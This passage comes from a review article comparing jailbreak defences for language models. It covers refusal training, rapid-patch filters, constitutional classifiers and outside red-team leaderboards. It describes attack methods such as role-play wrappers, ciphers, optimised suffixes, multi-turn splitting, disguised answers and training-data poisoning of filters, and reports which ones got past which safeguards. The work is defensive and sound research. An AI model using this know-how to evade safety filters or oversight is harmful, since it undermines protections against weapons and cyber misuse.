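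The method uses two copies of the model. One copy, the student, sees the wrapped request and writes a reply. The other, the teacher, stays frozen and sees only the direct request. It reads the student's reply and works out how likely it would have been to write each token itself. For each token, the training signal is

δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

Suppose the student opens with "Sure", to which it assigns a probability of 60%, while the teacher, given the plain request, assigns that opening 1%. Then δ = log(0.60 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.1, and training makes the opening less likely. If the student opens with an apology to which it assigns 30% and the teacher assigns 90%, δ is about −1.1 and training makes the apology more likely. The student's replies change as it trains, so training keeps correcting its current mistakes.

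The researchers trained three small open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests inside PAIR-style role-play and tested them on 100 other requests in the same format. They deliberately included no other attack styles. If the attack family counts as the template, this experiment tests a seen template with new goals. The results can't show whether refusal would extend to a cipher.

On a fixed set of attacks, old and new versions both looked nearly perfect, with success rates between 0% and 4%. An adaptive attacker separated them. For each defended model, the researchers trained a separate language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it when the target gave a harmful answer. It practised on 15 requests. On 83 others, it had eight sessions of up to five attempts each, and any success counted:

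| Model | No added training | Saved refusals | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper gives the older method's average as about 13% in the abstract but 5% in the main text, and the detailed figures above average 9.6%. The on-policy version still does better on the two Qwen models. With only 83 requests, the true rate could be up to about 4% even when the measured rate is 0%.

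The tie on gpt-oss-20b occurred because training on saved refusals left the model too impaired to help with harmful requests. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, while the on-policy version kept 88.4%. However, "minimal capability degradation" understates the losses in some other results. On graduate-level science questions, on-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 57.1% to 37.9%. The jailbreak experiments also give no refusal rate for harmless requests in the same fictional frames, so the models may have learned to refuse role-play in general.

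### The case that refusal can generalise

The WildJailbreak result suggests that a developer has to show the model a lot of templates. Two lines of work suggest otherwise.

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, from February 2025, argues that safety training generalises poorly because of the form of the training answers. Models trained on bare refusals did poorly against unfamiliar attacks, but did much better if they could make several attempts and keep the safest. They seemed to know enough to recognise the harm but to use that knowledge unreliably. The paper proposes training models to reason through written safety guidelines before answering. This improved their resistance to attack styles missing from training, which is the new-template condition. The result fits with Chua and colleagues' finding that signs of harm can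 reappear while a model writes its answer, since a model that reasons first has a chance to notice them before it commits to helping.

The other approach leaves all the model's weights frozen. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It picks 20% of the heads and learns when to turn each one up or down, by a factor of at most five. This requires learning roughly 10,000 numbers, for a model with billions of weights.

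The main experiment used 30 training examples, 15 harmless and 15 harmful. The harmful ones were split equally between direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised gibberish. The test used 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine attack types. Three of these types had appeared in training, so their prompts combined seen templates with new goals. For the other six, both the templates and the goals were new. The average rejection rate across five models rose from about 71% to 96.58%, and the models still answered 97.68% of ordinary harmless prompts.

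That average makes the generalisation look broader than it was. Five of the six unseen attack types are machine-optimised, like the gibberish in the training data, so they are new members of a familiar family. Several were also weak. The original Llama-3.1 already rejected 95% of the prompts from one of them. On two other models, the hardest attack type was one that training had included:

| Attack type | In training? | Rejected by DeepSeek-7B | Rejected by OpenChat-3.5 |
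|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | yes | 100% | 99% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | yes | 73% | 74% |
| Five unseen machine-optimised attacks | no | 95–98% | 91–97% |

If unseen attacks are easier to block than seen ones, a high score on unseen attacks says little about how well refusal travels.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it tested new templates and new requests, using attacks adapted to the defended models. The only harmful examples in the training data were 15 direct requests, without templates. Obidov and colleagues found that the defended models rejected 82% of PAIR attacks on average, compared with 49% for the undefended models. For machine-optimised suffixes, the averages were 89% and 70%.

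Attacks still succeeded about one time in seven overall, and more than one time in four on DeepSeek-7B. But training on direct requests alone had made these models much more resistant to attack, whereas it made little difference in the WildJailbreak experiment.

### The case that new structures keep breaking it

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) compares inputs that have the same meaning but different structures: one message or several, one image or several, the original language or a translation. Models that behaved safely with one version could fail with the other. The tests used finished models, so the closest held-out condition is a new template with a seen goal, though it is uncertain what the developers had trained on.

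This limits what the optimistic results above show, because nearly all of their test attacks put the whole request into a single written message. A model could refuse every role-play and gibberish suffix in those tests and still help with a request spread over five turns.

Consistency training on answers could in principle cover such cases, because it needs only two versions of the same request. The activation version would have more trouble, because it compares only the text that the two prompts share. Either way, someone has to think of the structure first. Wei and colleagues' comparison of model generations suggests that the number of structures to think of keeps growing. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand one common text encoding, so an attack using it succeeded 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and the success rate was 34%.

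### Training the attacker too

Developers who can't list every template in advance can try to automate the search. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with an attacking model, also called GPT-Red. The model was trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models.

The attacker learns by self-play, in which it and a group of defending models train against one another. In each round, the system picks a task for a defender, such as reading a web page, and gives the attacker a goal and one place where it may insert text. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it based on the result and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns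 a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Training then updates both models using these rewards.

As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip and recover during this cycle, with the more elaborate strategies appearing late in training. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training against a varied group of defenders rewarded it for finding each one's particular weakness.

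In a controlled comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attempts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests. This is cleaner evidence than the results for GPT-5.6, the main model that OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, because a new main model differs from the last one in many ways. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so the older models aren't a baseline without this kind of training.

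The tests on GPT-5.6 are still demanding. The researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and the whole domain of agentic coding, where the model works on software by itself. Robustness rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best. In a separate held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked the finished model afresh and succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection of human-written attacks.

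In terms of the grid, the stronger half tests harder attacks from a familiar source, and the held-out datasets mostly test new goals and settings. The human attacks come closest to testing both a new template and a new goal. In most of the other tests, GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and testing. This is a weakness because a defender could learn the patterns of one very inventive attacker.

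These results are also for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues report the robustness gains for injection. A model can resist an injection planted in a web page by ignoring any instruction that comes from the page. In a jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so the model has to judge the goal itself. Learning to recognise where an instruction comes from may be easier than learning to recognise harm. Self-play looks like a promising way to add variety to jailbreak training, but GPT-5.6's scores don't measure its resistance to jailbreaks.

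### Why the results disagree

Over-refusal is the explanation to rule out first, because a model that refuses everything passes every attack test. There is a rough way to check. Suppose training only made a model refuse more often at random, regardless of content. Attack success would then fall in the same proportion as the share of harmless requests it answers:

expected success = success before × (harmless answered after ÷ harmless answered before).

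For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gives 67.8% × 73.1 ÷ 98.1, or about 51%. The measured figure was 2.9%, so random refusal explains only a small part of the improvement. The same calculation for other training runs gives:

| Training | Success before | Expected from random refusal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful examples only, on human-written templates | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts, on human-written templates | 66% | 65% | 14% |
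| Irpan and colleagues, saved refusals, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 51% | 3% |
| Obidov and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| Obidov and colleagues, AttentionSwitch on 30 examples | 29% | 28% | 3% |

The check is crude because the harmless prompts don't use the same templates as the attacks, and for the last two rows they have no template at all. Still, it separates the results quite sharply. WildJailbreak's harmful-only training did no better on unfamiliar templates than random refusal would have. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples, which Obidov and colleagues ran for comparison, did only slightly better. It left the five models answering 24.64% of harmless prompts on average, and four of them scored about as well as guessing on a general knowledge test. In the other three rows, the models were clearly more likely to refuse attacks than harmless prompts,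 so over-refusal can't explain all the optimistic results.

Differences between the attacks tested explain some of the remaining variation in results. The high averages for AttentionSwitch depend heavily on machine-optimised suffixes, and the on-policy results on a single family of role-play attacks. Neither set includes the ciphers that got past Claude v1.3. Results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt, since saved refusals and on-policy training looked equally good against fixed attacks but not against adaptive ones.

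The results of training on direct requests are the hardest to reconcile. In the WildJailbreak experiment, this training cut the success rate of wrapped attacks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. In Obidov and colleagues' adaptive test, it cut PAIR's success rate from about 51% to 18%, counting anything the model didn't reject as a success. PAIR generates fluent prompts much like WildJailbreak's, so the type of attack probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

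The difference in results probably comes from the starting models. The WildJailbreak researchers began with a base model and removed refusals from its instruction data, so the model had to learn what to refuse from the new examples alone. Obidov and colleagues began with finished chat models that already rejected most direct requests and about half of PAIR's attacks. Their 15 examples only had to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, which may already have covered many templates because of the original developers' training data. Consistency training has the same advantage, since it depends on the model already refusing the direct request.

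On this reading, the two results are compatible because training on a few direct requests can strengthen refusal that is already broad but doesn't produce broad refusal in a model that lacks it. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A fairly small experiment could test this by applying both training methods to a base model and to its finished chat version, with the same attacks and the same judge.

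Such a test should also put harmless requests into the held-out templates. The WildJailbreak study measured over-refusal on the tactics it had trained on, and Obidov and colleagues measured it on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues used unfamiliar wrapping for their harmless requests, but didn't separate seen from unseen jailbreaks for the harmful ones. None of the three reports results for both harmful and harmless requests in the same unfamiliar family of templates.

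## Filters and rapid patching: blocking a template after seeing it

Retraining a large chat model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Many developers therefore add a filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so developers can update them far more often. To train a filter, developers can take a template that attackers have already used and fill it with many goals, or take a list of forbidden goals and put each one into many templates.

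### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggested that developers stop looking for a model that resists every attack, and instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. To do this from very few examples, they used a method they call jailbreak proliferation:

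1. The developer finds a conversation in which a jailbreak worked.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak.
3. The same language model writes new prompts that use this strategy to ask for other harmful things.
4. The developer trains a filter on these prompts and on ordinary harmless ones.

Suppose the observed jailbreak is a heist story written to elicit instructions for breaking into a building. Proliferation would produce similar stories with other goals, such as forging prescriptions or running online scams. Training the filter on these stories would expose it to the same format with many goals, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising words about buildings.

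Peng and colleagues tested this on six published strategies, including ciphers, PAIR's repeated rewriting, and conversations that escalate over several turns. For each strategy, the language model made 1,000 attempts to write new examples. The observed attacks and the two sets of test attacks used separate lists of 100 harmful goals. The filter screened prompts for GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

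After the filter trained on one observed example of each strategy, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. Both figures are relative to the original success rate.

Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. When the filter was trained on repeated copies of the observed examples instead, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using the strongest language model for proliferation instead of the weakest cut attack success by about 40%.

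They also tried four defences that needed fewer resources. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the observed attacks and their variants. These rules worked well against the same strategies but noticeably worse against the altered versions, probably because small changes in wording can defeat a text match.

The 99.6% figure is for seen templates with new goals, and the 93.6% figure is for close variants of seen templates. For example, one variant used a different cipher in a cipher attack, and another used more examples in an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The filter had seen all six strategies, so neither figure measures how well it would work against a new attack family.

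The experiment also provides little evidence about how the filter treats harmless requests in the same templates. Peng and colleagues kept refusals of harmless prompts close to their original level, but those prompts were ordinary chats from WildChat. The examples that used attack templates were all harmful, so the filter may have learned to block the templates themselves, much as FrameShield flags unusual framings. Blocking the template may be acceptable for a cipher that hardly anyone uses innocently, but not for a heist story.

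### When the next attack isn't a relative

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied filters using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained the filter every week, using the current version to label the next week's prompts and training the new version on those labels. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the retrained filter caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the fixed one caught 95.8%. Using human labels instead made no difference.

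The way the dataset was built probably helped the filter. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by repeatedly sampling from 76 templates on one website, each time with a new goal. A filter trained on a popular template one week would often be tested on it again the next, so the evaluation largely measured how well it blocked seen templates with new goals. When Piet and colleagues tried two machine-optimised attacks that were not in the dataset, the retrained filter caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

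Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got much better results when they held out one type of jailbreak at a time. Their small classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the type it hadn't seen. But all the prompts were in ordinary English and came from public collections, and three of the five types belonged to one broader group. The lowest score was for appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Together, the two studies suggest that template filters also work on attacks similar to those they have seen, but become much less reliable as attacks get less similar.

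Piet and colleagues built a second system to catch less familiar attacks. If a moderation tool flags a model's answer as harmful, a language model splits the prompt into its template and its goal. The system then puts ten other harmful goals into the template, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small chat model. If the answers cover at least five categories, the system reports a jailbreak.

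Counting categories matters because the chat model sometimes keeps answering the original goal instead of the new one. That produces ten harmful answers in only one category, which suggests that the prompt isn't a reusable template.

This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two unseen attacks, several times as many as the filter. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, partly because it can't detect a template that works for only one goal. It also had trouble separating the template from the goal when part of the prompt was gibberish. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add what it finds to the filter's training data.

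Rapid response depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Anthropic now has its model Claude do some of this work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which, after each response, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the conversation for misuse. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority.

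These percentages measure Claude's agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its filters.

### What a patch can break

A fix for one attack family can weaken a detector against others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, showed this with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. On three of four models, MTK missed nearly every attack from one family that relies on machine-optimised suffixes. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples resembling that family, then reset the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. Detection changed as follows:

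| Model | Target family, before | Target family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |

On Mistral-7B, the patch made detection worse for every group. The small loss on Llama-2-7B may be unrelated to the new family, because swapping in ordinary harmful prompts caused a similar drop. A filter that learns from added examples may also degrade less than a detector whose reference prompts are replaced. Still, the results are a good reason to retest old attacks after every patch.

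In the same study, a threshold that made MTK flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts made it flag between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, no detector that reads model internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

Patching has also become part of a dispute between a developer and a government. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted the United States to impose export controls. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This suggests the patch was thorough, but only against a technique Anthropic had already seen.

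Attackers can target the patching process itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who get a small share of tampered examples into the training data can make the filter block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. They note that Anthropic uses rapid response in its deployed safeguards.

### Starting from forbidden content

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built by starting from the harmful goal. The first step is to write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits high-school chemistry and forbids ways to acquire restricted chemicals.

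A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. The developers vary this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, alone or in combination. They vary harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which helps to prevent the filter from learning to block requests for their form alone. Rapid Response's training data lacked harmless examples varied in this way.

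The 2025 system uses two filters trained on this material. The input filter checks the prompt. The output filter estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer partway. An attacker therefore has to get a harmful request past the first filter and a recognisably harmful answer past the second.

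The system takes templates into account. For example, the researchers also trained the input filter to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output filter might not understand the code.

### One strategy for every question

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks within a single domain, such as chemical weapons. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and attackers can look elsewhere for missing answers, but the example shows why the researchers cared less about isolated successes.

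The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In over 3,000 hours, 183 active participants failed to find a strategy that worked on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, the best strategy worked on five.

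The prototype was too strict to deploy, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Some of the apparent successes were also weak. Many of the best attempts relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or on getting very long answers that scored well with the automated grader. The questions also varied in difficulty, and four reports contained answers to the hardest one while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest.

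An improved version of the filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It increased compute use by 23.7%. On about 10,000 generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This test included techniques missing from the training data, so it is better evidence about new templates than Rapid Response's test. The result may slightly overstate the filters' effectiveness, because the researchers seem to have used the same collection of jailbreaks to set their thresholds.

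In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and asked participants to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline.

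The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic also chose not to update the filters during the week, although it could have studied the attempts and patched the weaknesses it found.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing revealed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the prompt.

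This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, it is a probe of the chat model's own activations, which adds almost no compute because the model produces those activations anyway. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with the full classifier's.

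Combining the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. The two made different mistakes more often than two ordinary classifiers did. The probe worked best when it used every layer and got worse as it used fewer.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is a strategy that got a system to answer more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

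| System | Cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer classifiers clearly need less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports a refusal rate 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop may come from changes such as different thresholds rather than the new design.

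The evidence on robustness is less certain than the ranking suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together produced 8 in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that they improve on the older one but doesn't show which of the three is best. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment rules between some of the tests.

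In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight target questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. This result can't rule out a universal jailbreak. No bounty participant found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found universal jailbreaks against a deployed version of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* still invites reports of more.

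### Known templates or harmful content?

Suppose someone uses a new puzzle template to ask about a nerve agent. A filter trained on older templates may miss it, but a content filter may detect the nerve agent in the prompt or the answer and block the first attempt. If the same person uses the puzzle to ask for a phishing email, a content filter trained only on weapons will probably not block it. Once a developer has seen the puzzle, a template filter can block both requests.

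Patching is most useful when early failures do little damage. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate if a single harmful answer could cause a disaster. Patching is better suited to harms that require prolonged use of a jailbroken model, or to attackers who first try a template on minor requests, which gives the developer some warning.

Content filters can block attacks that use a template nobody has seen before, but they have to detect the harmful content. This is difficult when answers are disguised or when harmless subjects are close to forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the full classifier did.

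A general content filter can also be much weaker against one attack family than another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that let through 3% of attacks from an evolutionary search but 19% of attacks written by a language model. The second method did better even though it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first. Testing only the first attack would have made the filter seem far stronger than it was.

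Both kinds of filter protect only the conversations they are run on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Software faults can also leave gaps in protection. During the first bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the system kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output filter had flagged the answer.

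Developers can combine filters with rapid patching by adding each new template to a content filter's training data, filled in with both harmful and harmless requests. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, training on more kinds of rewriting generally made the filters more accurate. Neither public contest measured how much patching would add, because Anthropic kept the filters fixed during the February test and the bounties scored each system as it stood. A contest that let the developer retrain the filter every night would show whether the developer can patch faster than attackers find new templates.

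## Tests of deployed models by outside evaluators

Anthropic set the questions, the pass mark and the rules for its own bounties. Outside evaluators choose their own, and they can run the same test on several companies' models. Their results vary greatly between models. One fixed text gets harmful help with nearly every request on some current models, while 1,500 recombined attacks produced no universal jailbreak on others.

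### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

AISI's red team works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

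AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about a 40-fold increase. The finished attacks worked about equally well.

The two times measure somewhat different work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. Some of the increase could therefore come from the second developer blocking well-known templates. The seven-hour figure is more informative because it shows how long an expert took to break a system when published attacks no longer worked. But each figure comes from one test, and a different expert might have taken much more or less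 time.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of request, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on several recent systems.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. These scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits Wei and colleagues' 2023 argument that making models larger wouldn't fix jailbreaks. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much developers invest in their defences.

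AISI has continued to break strong safeguards in 2026. In February, it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but hacking is a different kind of misuse, so the comparison doesn't show whether defences against biological misuse have improved.

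### Putting a price on a universal jailbreak

AISI doesn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, but FAR.AI names the models on the cost-based leaderboard it launched in July 2026. The leaderboard's test is a large experiment in recombination, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

Timm and colleagues collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums and reduced them to 67 building blocks, similar to WildTeaming's tactics. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Each attack could be used with any goal, and none changed in response to the target's replies.

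The 360 goals cover five domains equally: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests for information that is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and in the other half, the harmful purpose is obvious.

Trying every attack on every goal would take 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages:

1. They ran each attack on eight goals from each domain, and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four.
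2. They ran the remaining attacks on 24 different goals from the same domain, and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 goals in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

The first stage discards few strong attacks. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight.

"Universal" here means universal within one domain. An attack that works on most cyber requests and nothing else still counts. These are the results for the four main models:

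| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of those from the random search. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Most of the random search's universal jailbreaks worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in at least three.

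The expert's attacks did well in the same domains as the random attacks, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Some building blocks raised the success rate on both models and in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. This suggests some tactics suit particular kinds of goal, which few studies are designed to detect. But Timm and colleagues illustrate this with only six building blocks, so it isn't clear how common such pairings are.

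A newer version of a model isn't necessarily safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did the two models that came after them.

### How reliable are the prices and counts?

The $58 and $278 are averages: the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the average counts ten variations on one idea as ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. The estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the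 domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing.

By this second measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer breaks for under $300, but the order of the models stays the same. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The $14,000 figure relies on a standard rule for tests with no successes. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below about 3 in 1,000, and finding one at that rate would be expensive. The estimate applies only to someone who searches in the same way. It is also identical for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so it can't show which is stronger.

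The automated judge could distort the counts too. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. It counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. An attack has to score 75% to count, so if the judge missed the same share everywhere, the attack would have to work on about 98% of goals. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that worked on every goal would score about 67% on average and fall below the threshold.

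The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a strong jailbreak tends to produce full answers, which are easier to recognise. Ten attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the true numbers for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are likely higher than published, and their clean results in biology are weaker evidence than they look.

Undetected successful jailbreaks are a less likely explanation for the zeros at the bottom of the table. Human reviewers checked a random sample of 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models related to the two that resisted the attacks, and ultimately judged that none was a successful jailbreak.

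Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A universal jailbreak on the leaderboard could therefore rank high or low on the severity scales that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have proposed.

### One text for nearly every request

Two other FAR.AI tests used far fewer attacks and got more extreme results. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then used a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time. Two other attacks each succeeded on 99.6%.

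The public jailbreak is a fixed template that was available to DeepSeek before it released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the company apparently hadn't patched it. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they adapted published ones for their own test.

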